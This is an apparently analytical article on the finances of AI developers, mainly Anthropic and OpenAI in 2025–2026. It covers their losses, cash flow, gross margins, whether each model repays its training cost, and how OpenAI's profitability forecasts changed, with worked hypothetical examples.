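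How a company counts revenue also affects its margins. Cloud companies such as Amazon resell Anthropic's models, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half, according to PitchBook. Anthropic records them at the full price the customer pays and treats the cloud company's fee as an expense. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and Anthropic spends $70 to serve them. Anthropic's profit is $10 on $100 of revenue, a margin of 10%. If it recorded only the $80 it receives, the same profit would be a margin of 12.5%. The dollar profit or loss is the same either way, so it is the safer figure for comparing companies whose accounting differs.

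### Cash flow and cash reserves

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, but its business brought in more cash than it used. Mowshowitz and PitchBook both put its operating cash flow, which is cash received from customers minus cash paid to run the business, at $3.9 billion. This figure excludes money from investors, including the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May, and the $482 million it spent on equipment. Subtracting the equipment spending gives free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, by Tully's calculation. Cash burn is negative free cash flow, so Anthropic burned no cash over this period.

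Two steps lead from the operating loss to the cash flow. Figures are in millions of dollars, and the steps are computed from Tully's totals.

| First half of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −693 |
| Pay in shares and other items left out of adjusted profit | about +2,310 |
| Timing of payments, interest and other differences | about +2,310 |
| Operating cash flow | 3,930 |
| Equipment | −482 |
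| Free cash flow | about 3,450 |

Part of the cash came from sources that may not last. A fast-growing company often collects from customers before it pays its suppliers, and it loses that advantage when growth slows. Anthropic also spends little on equipment because it rents. Tully noted that the company has begun to buy chips for data centres that other companies run, which will require far more cash upfront.

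Suppose two developers need the same servers. One buys them for $20 billion and expects to use them for five years. The other rents them for $5 billion a year. In the first year the buyer burns $20 billion in cash, but its accountants spread the cost over five years, so only $4 billion counts towards that year's operating loss. The renter burns $5 billion, all of which counts towards its operating loss. The buyer therefore looks better on operating loss and much worse on cash burn, although both have the same servers.

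xAI is closer to the buyer, since it has built very large data centres of its own. Its results now fall within those of SpaceX, where Tully describes capital spending as "mushrooming". SpaceX's group accounts also include rockets and satellites, so its overall loss or profit is a poor guide to how xAI is doing. The two companies' finances are not even separate from Anthropic's. Anthropic has agreed to rent computing from SpaceX, which means that some of Anthropic's costs will become revenue for the owner of a rival.

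Reports differ on how much cash Anthropic holds, mostly because they count different things. Tully gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after the May round. Mowshowitz says the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion at the end of September is for "liquidity", which includes a credit line that Anthropic would have to repay if it drew on it. The November IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most of that went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold.

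By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money since its founding in 2021, about a tenth of the net loss it reported for the first nine months of 2026 alone. Most of their money was still in the bank rather than spent on past losses. Anthropic was holding it to spend on computing, and has promised to buy about $895 billion worth of computing over the coming years.

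### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI loses far more on its operations. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is a loss of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. TechSpot's figures from June 2026 match these.

OpenAI's net loss is less certain than its operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors put it at $60.4 billion and Zitron at about $38.5 billion. Since the reports agree on the operating loss, the $22 billion difference must come from items outside operations. Cape Fear Advisors attribute the roughly $40 billion gap between their operating and net losses to OpenAI's convertible instruments and preferred shares, which rose in value with the company, the same effect as at Anthropic. That doesn't explain why the two net loss figures differ. They may come from different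 lines of the same accounts, because companies with a complicated ownership structure often report both a total loss and the part that belongs to particular shareholders. Until OpenAI publishes its accounts, the operating loss is the better figure to use.

Much of what OpenAI lost went to one of its own investors. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on providing its services, and close to half of the entire $34 billion. That would be nearly $17 billion in one year, more than the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Not all of it is profit, since Microsoft has to build and run the data centres, but a shareholder that sells this much to the company can tolerate losses that would worry an investor without such sales, such as a pension fund.

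In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its adjusted margin improved to −109% from −150% a quarter earlier, but the dollar loss still grew slightly. Revenue had risen by nearly 50%, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion and, at a margin of −150%, a loss of about $10 billion.

The table compares the two companies by operating result as a share of revenue (dollar figures in billions).

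| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Share of revenue | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 | −35% | Computed from the filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 | +8% | Filed, unaudited |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% | Filed, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 | −160% | Press reports |
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | 5.7 | about −7.0 | −122% | Leaked; loss computed |
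| OpenAI, Q2 2026, adjusted | about 6.7 | about −10 | −150% | Press reports; dollar figures computed |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026, adjusted | 10.0 | −10.9 | −109% | Press reports |

OpenAI's first-quarter figures come from The Information, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on Augment, a marketplace for private shares. The page warns that the two companies may define their margins differently. OpenAI's adjusted figures also leave out some costs, so its unadjusted losses were larger. But different definitions can't explain a gap this wide. To match OpenAI's adjusted margin in the third quarter, Anthropic would have had to lose about $18.5 billion on its operations, but it made $2.5 billion on its own adjusted measure.

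Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by roughly $1.25 for each extra dollar of revenue. It had been spending $2.50 per dollar of revenue, so its margin improved even as its loss grew. To reduce the loss, it has to get the added cost per extra dollar of revenue below $1. Anthropic's adjusted costs rose by about 96 cents per extra dollar of revenue over the same period, even with its expensive short-term computing.

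OpenAI's quarterly operating losses add up to around $28 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than twenty times Anthropic's. But Anthropic's net loss for those months was $104 billion, which is more than either estimate of OpenAI's net loss for all of 2025. Ranking the companies by these net losses would give the misleading impression that Anthropic was the one spending recklessly.

### Losses as evidence of investors' reasons

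Anthropic's $104 billion loss resulted from its investors' optimism, so their willingness to keep funding the company despite the loss isn't independent evidence that they expect something extraordinary. Investors raised the price of its shares, the higher price made the notes more valuable, and the notes produced the loss. The loss would have been just as large if the investors had been ordinary venture funds, suppliers or speculators paying the same price.

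Operating losses are better evidence, but they seem to have little to do with what investors will pay. In late 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, only a sixth less than Anthropic's $1.5 trillion at its IPO. Yet OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic was close to breaking even. Investors in OpenAI must expect its costs to fall relative to its revenue, or its revenue to become enormous. Both a venture investor and a believer in transformative AI could expect that.

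Anthropic's case weakens one argument for the transformative view, which is that covering large, permanent losses with no sign of customers suggests an unusual motive. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each bring in over $100,000 a year, and its business produced cash in the first half of 2026. An ordinary growth investor would readily fund such a company. The price investors pay and the amount of computing Anthropic wants to buy still need explaining, since neither follows from its present losses.

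The third quarter also came close to providing a test that could separate the explanations, because Anthropic's sales disappointed. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered its expected valuation by only about 4%. The drop may have been small because investors were looking past the next few quarters of sales, but Mowshowitz thought they already knew that Anthropic's models had lost ground to rivals in practical use. Since research and sales had disappointed at the same time, a venture investor and a believer in transformative AI would both have had a reason to pay less, and both had already had time to do so.

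The IPO price is equally hard to interpret. A week before the third-quarter accounts appeared, Tully reported that people expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors' concern about the slower growth and thinner margin could explain the lower price. But the shares closed 17% higher on their first day, at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, so the banks may have caused much of the shortfall by pricing the shares cautiously.

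Losses affect what investors can do next. OpenAI still depends on new money, so each time its investors agree to keep funding it, outsiders learn something about what those investors value. Anthropic has enough cash to go without new investment for some time, depending on how quickly its computing bills come due. Its shareholders can push the share price down by selling to one another, but they can't easily stop the company from spending what it has already raised. OpenAI's next funding rounds should therefore reveal more about what investors value than Anthropic's, particularly if they follow a bad quarter.

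Even the operating loss combines the cost of answering customers' questions today with the cost of training models that will earn nothing until a later quarter. A company can report a large operating loss because it is training a much bigger model while its existing ones are very profitable, or because it loses money on every customer. Investors would have good reason to fund the first company and little reason to fund the second, but they can't tell the two apart from the operating loss alone.

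## Whether each new model earns back its cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI developers' accounts look bad because they combine the income from one model with the cost of training the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* quotes him as saying "every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar case.

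### Profitable models, unprofitable company

On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei gave the example of a company that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and brings in $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training a successor. The first model has earned twice its cost, yet the company loses $100 million in 2023 and $800 million in 2024.

The general version needs three quantities. C is what the company spent on training last year. m is the gross profit it earns this year for each dollar of C, where gross profit means revenue minus the cost of running the models for users. g is the factor by which training spending grows from one year to the next. The company earns mC this year and spends gC on training, so:

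cash result = C × (m − g)

In Amodei's example, C is $100 million, m is 2 and g is 10, which gives −$800 million. The table starts with a training cost of $1 billion, keeps m at 2, and shows figures in billions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training grows fourfold (g = 4)** | | | |
| Gross profit | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Training | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Result | −2 | −8 | −32 |
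| **Training grows by half (g = 1.5)** | | | |
| Gross profit | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Training | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 |
| Result | +0.5 | +0.75 | +1.125 |

Every model in the table earns back twice its cost (m = 2), but the company's losses grow each year when g is 4, and its profits grow each year when g is 1.5. A model is profitable if m is above 1, but the company is profitable only if m is above g.

The ratio of a model's earnings to its training cost, m, can't be calculated from a developer's loss alone. Suppose two invented developers, Birch and Cedar, each spent $1 billion on training last year and each lose $2 billion this year. Birch earns $2 billion from its models and spends $4 billion training the next one. Cedar earns $0.5 billion and spends $2.5 billion. If both then keep their training budgets flat, Birch earns $8 billion next year, spends $4 billion on training and has $4 billion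 left. Cedar earns $1.25 billion and spends $2.5 billion, and it will keep losing $1.25 billion a year until it cuts its spending or its models earn more.

Birch's position may be weaker than it looks, because m can depend on g. If Birch holds its budget steady while its rivals quadruple theirs, customers may leave for better models. If m fell to 0.8, Birch would lose money as well, and it could never safely collect the profits its models seemed likely to earn. If all the developers slowed down together, Birch's models would stay competitive for longer and m might rise.

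Amodei's example also uses revenue where the formula uses gross profit. If running the model costs 60 cents per dollar of revenue, $200 million of revenue leaves $80 million, which does not cover the model's $100 million cost.

### Gross margins

OpenAI's gross margin, or gross profit as a share of revenue, fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 as the cost of running its models quadrupled to $8.4 billion, according to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. The company had been aiming for 46%. Software companies typically have gross margins of 60% to 80%.

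OpenAI's margin is low partly because most people use ChatGPT for free. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, cites a report that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on serving users in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. Counting only that $4.5 billion against OpenAI's $13.1 billion of revenue gives a margin of about 66%, which is normal for software. But OpenAI can't simply drop the free users, because they are its main source of future subscribers.

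Anthropic projected a margin of around 40% for 2025. Before Anthropic published its accounts for the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook estimated a margin of 44% for that quarter and calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins are not quite comparable. Until 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI counted as revenue only 20% of what customers paid for its models through cloud partners, and it did not pay for the computing. Those sales were therefore almost pure profit. Anthropic records the full price, which gives it a lower margin on the same kind of sale.

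### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Sevilla and colleagues made the most detailed public attempt to find out whether a frontier model repaid its cost. They examined GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Outsiders have figures only for the company as a whole, so they counted everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models.

Revenue came to about $6 billion. The estimated cost of running the models was a little over $4 billion, based on OpenAI's reported 33% margin for the year and the assumption that the cost rose in line with revenue. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, or 30% of revenue. Varying the assumptions gave a 90% range of 25% to 45% for this margin. Staff, marketing and administration used up roughly all of the gross profit, before any research costs.

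The cost of developing GPT-5 is harder to estimate, because research for one model helps with others. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on it began after OpenAI released its previous major model, o3, in April 2025. From then until August, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development. Each dollar returned about 40 cents while GPT-5 was the company's main model, so m was about 0.4. With the research cost held at $5 billion, their range of margins gives an m between 0.3 and 0.54. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back its cost.

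The study left out the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI agreed to give Microsoft, treating it as a division of profit rather than a real cost. But OpenAI's other shareholders don't get that money. Subtracting it leaves about $0.8 billion and lowers m to 0.16.

A four-month window may understate the return on GPT-5's research, since that research will also help later models. Dividing a year's gross profit by the same year's research spending avoids having to choose a window, and gives m/g. For OpenAI in 2025, that is about $4.3 billion divided by the study's estimate of $15 billion, or 0.29. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that OpenAI's computing spending grew threefold a year. If research spending grew equally fast, m was about 0.9 over a full year. This is well above 0.4, but it still means that OpenAI's models were not quite earning back their cost.

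OpenAI's finances may have improved since. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* reports that the company was on track for a small operating profit in 2026, excluding the cost of computing for research. On that account, investors' money pays mainly for research computing.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

Anthropic's prospectus gives one figure for all its computing, without separating training from serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported a split of $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion of computing for research in the first half of 2026. These add up to $12.1 billion, but the filing's total for computing and infrastructure is $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). At least one of Kahn's figures must therefore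 include other costs, perhaps researchers' pay.

In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) object that the prospectus also omits how many tokens Anthropic processes and what each one costs. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers bill most customers. American oil producers have to publish their output, average price and average cost per barrel, and Strauss and O'Reilly want a similar rule for AI companies.

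The published totals are still enough to calculate a minimum for m. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. If all of that computing served customers, gross profit would be $14.4 billion, and any computing used for training instead would make it higher. Anthropic's computing in 2025 cost about $7.3 billion, as calculated from its revenue and compute efficiency. Counting all of that as training gives a minimum for m of 14.4 / 7.3, or about 2, in only nine months.

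Some of the 2026 revenue came from models that Anthropic trained in 2026, so a year's delay between training and revenue may be too long. Assuming a half-year delay gives almost the same result. From April to September 2026, revenue exceeded all computing costs by $13.1 billion, about twice the $6.3 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the previous six months.

This minimum includes only computing and leaves out the cloud companies' fees, which Anthropic doesn't disclose. If those companies kept 20% of the price on 45% of Anthropic's sales, the nine-month figure would fall from 2 to 1.6. Including researchers' pay would lower it further. Even so, Amodei's claim seems to be true of Anthropic in 2026, while Altman's was probably false of OpenAI in late 2025.

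Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing spending is growing about fourfold a year, but the company has come close to breaking even because its revenue grew even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, computing costs rose by 64%, less than half as fast as revenue. In the third quarter, Strauss and O'Reilly found that they rose by 77%, much faster than revenue. One year of very fast sales growth is weak evidence of what m will be once growth slows.

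### What could push the return down

Frontier models don't stay at the frontier for long. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and Sevilla and colleagues compare models to infrastructure that wears out quickly. But customers can stay with a company after it replaces the model they first paid for. Rijo noted that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, even though the company's models had changed several times since then.

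It is less clear whether customers will stay. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it took in that quarter. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra.

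Some of the spending may also have been wasteful. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Finance departments may later stop some of the spending included in a retention figure of 900%.

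Prices are falling too. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.7 and now charges $20 for Opus 5.5. The cost of serving customers has probably fallen faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that the computing needed for a given task fell by more than 40%.

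Cheaper serving raises the margin m only if developers keep some of the saving. Suppose a task sells for $1 and costs 60 cents to run, and both figures then halve. The margin is still 40%, but the profit per task drops from 40 cents to 20, so the developer has to sell twice as many tasks to earn the same amount. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is rising faster than computing costs are falling, so demand has grown quickly enough so far. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) finds that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving and that private lenders cover the difference. Those prices should rise if the lenders stop covering it.

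Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what developers can charge for older models. According to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and cost 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Sonnet. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* reports a similar gap for output tokens, with the Chinese developer DeepSeek normally charging $3.48 per million, or 87 cents during a sale, compared with $25 for Opus 4.7.

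Most customers have nonetheless kept paying for the expensive models. China's six leading AI firms, several of which publish open-weight models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Benchmarks may miss much of what businesses pay for. But a developer has to keep training new models to stay ahead of free ones, so open-weight rivals put pressure on g as well as m.

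Research that never reaches customers also lowers m, though accounts of a model's cost often leave it out. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model's final training run and $4 billion on the experiments before it, many of which fail. If the model earns $2 billion, m is 2 when only the final run is counted and 0.4 when the experiments are included. Investors should use the 0.4 figure, because nobody knows beforehand which experiments will fail. Some failures save money later by ruling out bad ideas, so charging all of them to a single model overstates its cost a little.

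### Do investors need transformative AI?

If training costs keep growing fourfold a year, within four years no company could earn them back in anything like today's economy. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its computing costs by $7.1 billion, an annual rate of about $28 billion. If this surplus had to quadruple every year to keep up with training costs, it would have to reach $7.3 trillion a year after four years, more than a fifth of current US GDP.

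An ordinary investor can instead expect g to fall. If m stays at 2 and g falls to 1.5, the developer becomes very profitable without transformative AI. Some slowdown is likely in any case. The technology industry's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that producing computing power faster would require dramatic economic change.

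The slowdown may not come soon, however. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the first constraint on developers. Anthropic has also signed contracts that require it to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is about three times what it spent on computing in the previous twelve months. It could shift some of that capacity from training to serving customers, but only if there were enough demand. Amodei has said that a company could go bankrupt if it overestimated its growth when reserving data centres (Fortune, 2026).

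OpenAI's m was about 0.9 in 2025, so it would have lost money that year even if its research spending had stopped growing. Its investors therefore need its models to earn more. Ordinary sources of revenue, such as advertising, could be enough. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that ads in ChatGPT could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users. An extra $5 billion in 2025, at little additional serving cost, would have raised m to about 1.9.

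Competition is a bigger obstacle to the ordinary case, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company plans to use AI to build successor models and will lose to its rivals if it can't. If that is right, Anthropic's shareholders can't count on the company to cut its training budget and collect the profits. They need either its rivals to slow down too or AI to make research much cheaper, and relying on the latter is close to betting on transformative AI.

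Some investors seem to care how much a developer earns from its computing. In April 2026 Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because the company was spending heavily on computing, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. Investors who expected transformative AI soon might have preferred the company with more computing. But Anthropic's sales were also growing faster, which would have attracted either kind of investor.

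## Forecasts of future losses and dates of profitability

Investors' returns from a loss-making developer depend on its later years, so its forecasts for those years matter more to them than last quarter's loss. OpenAI wrote its forecasts for investors and business partners, and reporters who obtained the documents made them public. The table lists the forecasts in order. Figures marked "computed" come from adding or dividing reported ones.

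| Made or reported | Measure | Amount | First positive year | Revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Losses | $44 billion, 2023–2028 | 2029 | $100 billion in 2029 | The Information |
| Early 2025 | Cash burn | $34 billion, 2025–2029 (computed) | 2029 | $174 billion in 2030 (computed) | The Information |
| Summer 2025 | Cash burn | $115 billion through 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | $200 billion in 2030 | The Information, The Wall Street Journal |
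| Early 2026 | Cash burn | $111 billion more, through 2030 | 2030 | $280 billion in 2030 (computed) | The Information |
| July 2026 | Negative free cash flow | $278 billion, 2026–2030 | – | $350 billion in 2030 | Financial Times |
| December 2026 | Cash burn | $45 billion in 2026, $40 billion in 2027 | – | $105 billion in 2027 | The Information |

### How OpenAI's forecasts changed

*OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024) reported the first forecast, an implied loss of $14 billion in 2026, excluding stock-based compensation. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, which presented the 2024 projections as if they were new, reported that OpenAI also expected a profit of $14 billion in 2029.

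The $44 billion is a total of losses, while the later forecasts are of cash flow. OpenAI burned only $340 million in cash in the first half of 2024, though it lost billions that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* suggests this is partly because Microsoft seemed to provide some of its investment as credits for its cloud service. Computing paid for with credits adds to OpenAI's loss but uses no cash.

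The same gap appears in the plan that OpenAI showed investors in summer 2025. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) gives an operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028, based on documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained. The Information reported in September 2025 that cash burn for 2028 would be $47 billion. Both figures seem to come from the same plan, because Smith reports a 2026 cash burn of 57% of revenue, which is also the ratio in The Information's figures for that year ($17 billion of cash burn on $30 billion of revenue).

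That plan raised expected cash burn through 2029 by $80 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025). OpenAI raised the forecast again a few months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives three versions of the forecast year by year. The table adds the latest figures, with cash flow in billions of dollars.

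| Year | Early 2025 | Summer 2025 | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 | |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | |

Within about a year, OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2025 to 2029 rose from $34 billion to $226 billion, but its first forecast year of positive cash flow slipped only from 2029 to 2030. The forecast surplus for 2030 hardly changed, although OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for that year by more than $100 billion. This may be a coincidence, or OpenAI may have chosen the 2030 result first and fitted the earlier years to it.

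Some reports, including *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), described the July 2026 forecast as an improvement on May's, when OpenAI projected about $305 billion of negative free cash flow. But the yearly figures from early 2026 add up to a net burn of $179 billion over the same five years. If OpenAI measured the July and early 2026 figures in the same way, its outlook worsened by about $99 billion between the two forecasts.

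In OpenAI's December forecast, cash burn in 2026 is about 80% higher than in the early 2026 forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), while burn in 2027 is $17 billion lower. The total for the two years rises only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so OpenAI has mostly moved spending from 2027 to 2026.

The lower figure for 2027 depends on very fast growth. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI expects revenue to triple from $35 billion to $105 billion. Early in 2026, it had expected revenue of $62 billion for 2027. If revenue were $62 billion and OpenAI kept 52 cents of each dollar after serving costs, it would have about $22 billion less to spend than it now expects. If its other spending didn't change, it would burn $62 billion in cash.

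OpenAI's revenue forecasts have so far been fairly accurate. It took in $13.1 billion in 2025, $100 million more than it had forecast, and it is on course to beat its forecast of $30 billion for 2026. Its cost forecasts have been poor beyond the current year. Early in 2025 it expected to burn $8 billion in 2026, and it now expects to burn more than five times as much. An investor who relied on these forecasts would have judged demand correctly but greatly underestimated how much more money OpenAI would need.

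### Anthropic's forecasts and results

In summer 2025, Anthropic reportedly told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028. Smith adds that the company planned to burn about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027. Under both companies' plans at the time, OpenAI would burn roughly 14 times as much cash as Anthropic before turning a profit.

Anthropic has done much better than the plan. Its business produced cash in the first half of 2026, even after equipment spending, while the plan implied a burn of more than $5 billion at its actual revenue. For the second quarter, Anthropic projected its first quarterly operating profit, $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, and it made $974 million on $11.6 billion. Revenue was 6% above the projection and profit was 74% above it, because profit was the small difference between large revenue and large costs.

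The second-quarter projection was a weak test of forecasting because Augment was already writing about it on 4 June, when two of the quarter's three months were over. The 2025 forecast was harder to make, and Anthropic was too cautious. Anthropic had also warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable once more of its computing bills came due, and it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

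Anthropic could still make an operating profit for the whole of 2026, two years early, if it earns more than $1.26 billion in the fourth quarter. But one profitable year would not mean it had become reliably profitable. Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect positive free cash flow until 2030, according to *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had positive free cash flow in early 2026, so these analysts must expect it to burn cash again as it buys more computing.

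### How a company builds such a forecast

A revenue forecast starts with the number of users and what each will pay. In early 2026 OpenAI had 910 million weekly users and aimed for 2.75 billion by 2030. It expected about $150 billion from consumers in 2030, or $55 per weekly user. ChatGPT's revenue in 2025 was about $10 billion, or $11 per weekly user at the early 2026 count. To meet this forecast, OpenAI needs about three times as many users and five times as much revenue from each.

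Much of the increase has to come from users who pay nothing today. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to earn $2 from each free user in 2026 and $15 in 2030, through shopping commissions or possibly advertising. The October 2024 forecast had relied more on price increases, which might have doubled the cost of ChatGPT by 2029.

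After paying to run its models, OpenAI kept 33% of its revenue in 2025. It expected to keep between 52% and 67% in later years, but had previously hoped for 70% by 2029.

OpenAI's early 2026 forecast put 2027 revenue at $62 billion. A margin of 52% would leave $32 billion to cover training and all remaining costs. OpenAI planned to spend about $65 billion on training alone, a shortfall of $33 billion. It forecast a total cash burn of $57 billion, so roughly another $24 billion must have been for staff, marketing, data centres and other costs. To stop burning cash in 2027 on this plan, OpenAI would have had to give up nearly all of its training.

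### What delays break-even

Suppose Elm, a hypothetical developer, has revenue of $30 billion in its first year and keeps 60% of it after serving costs. Training and all other costs start at $40 billion and grow by 30% a year because Elm has signed long-term computing contracts. The table compares revenue growth of 60% a year with growth of 50% (figures in billions of dollars).

| Year | Training and other costs | Gross profit, 60% growth | Result | Gross profit, 50% growth | Result |
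|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 18 | −22 | 18 | −22 |
| 2 | 52 | 29 | −23 | 27 | −25 |
| 3 | 68 | 46 | −22 | 41 | −27 |
| 4 | 88 | 74 | −14 | 61 | −27 |
| 5 | 114 | 118 | +4 | 91 | −23 |
| 6 | 149 | 189 | +40 | 137 | −12 |
| 7 | 193 | 302 | +109 | 205 | +12 |

Slower growth delays break-even from year 5 to year 7 and raises the total burn before break-even from $81 billion to $136 billion. Elm's investors would find out late, because in year 2 the two paths differ by less than $2 billion, which is easy to dismiss as a temporary slowdown.

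A formula gives the time to break-even. Let F be training and other costs in the first year, G the gross profit in that year, r the growth rate of revenue and c the growth rate of costs:

years to break-even = ln(F / G) / ln((1 + r) / (1 + c))

Elm's costs are 2.2 times its gross profit at the start, so to break even, its revenue has to outgrow its costs by a factor of 2.2. That takes 3.8 years if revenue grows by 60% a year and 5.6 years if it grows by 50%. If costs grow as fast as revenue, Elm never breaks even.

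The next table starts from the case with 60% growth and changes one input at a time.

| Change | First positive year | Total burn before it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $81 billion |
| Serving each user costs 10% more | 6 | $96 billion |
| 10% fewer users every year | 6 | $106 billion |
| Prices 10% lower, with the same usage | 6 | $125 billion |
| Revenue grows by 50% a year, not 60% | 7 | $136 billion |
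| Training and other costs grow by 40% a year, not 30% | 7 | $180 billion |

The growth rates matter most because their effects compound. Growth of 50% leaves revenue 23% below the original path by year 5, a larger change than a single cut of 10%. Misjudging growth by this much is also a much easier mistake to make, because nobody can forecast an AI company's growth four years ahead to within ten percentage points.

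OpenAI pushed back its expected date of profitability because of higher projected costs. Between early 2025 and that summer, it raised its revenue forecast for 2030 by about 15% but moved its first profitable year from 2029 to 2030. In early 2026, it kept its revenue forecast for that year at $30 billion but raised the year's training budget from $19 billion to $32 billion. This increased its projected cash burn but did not delay the date again.

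Part of that spending is a choice. Smith reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in November 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to. On Epoch AI's estimates, that would have meant spending almost nothing on research. Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't trying to break even because he thought having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely danger for the company than having too much.

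### A giant company or a transformed economy

An investor can believe OpenAI's revenue forecasts for 2030 without expecting economic growth to change. Revenue of $200 billion to $280 billion would put OpenAI level with the biggest software companies, since Microsoft's revenue was about $280 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even the $350 billion in the July 2026 version of the forecast is only about 1% of current US GDP.

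The sources of the money also look ordinary. Consumers would provide more than half of the $280 billion. The $55 a year for each user is roughly what Meta earns from each daily user, mostly through advertising. Hardware and other new products would bring in only $15 billion. OpenAI would need an enormous audience and a good advertising business, which Google and Meta have built with much weaker AI.

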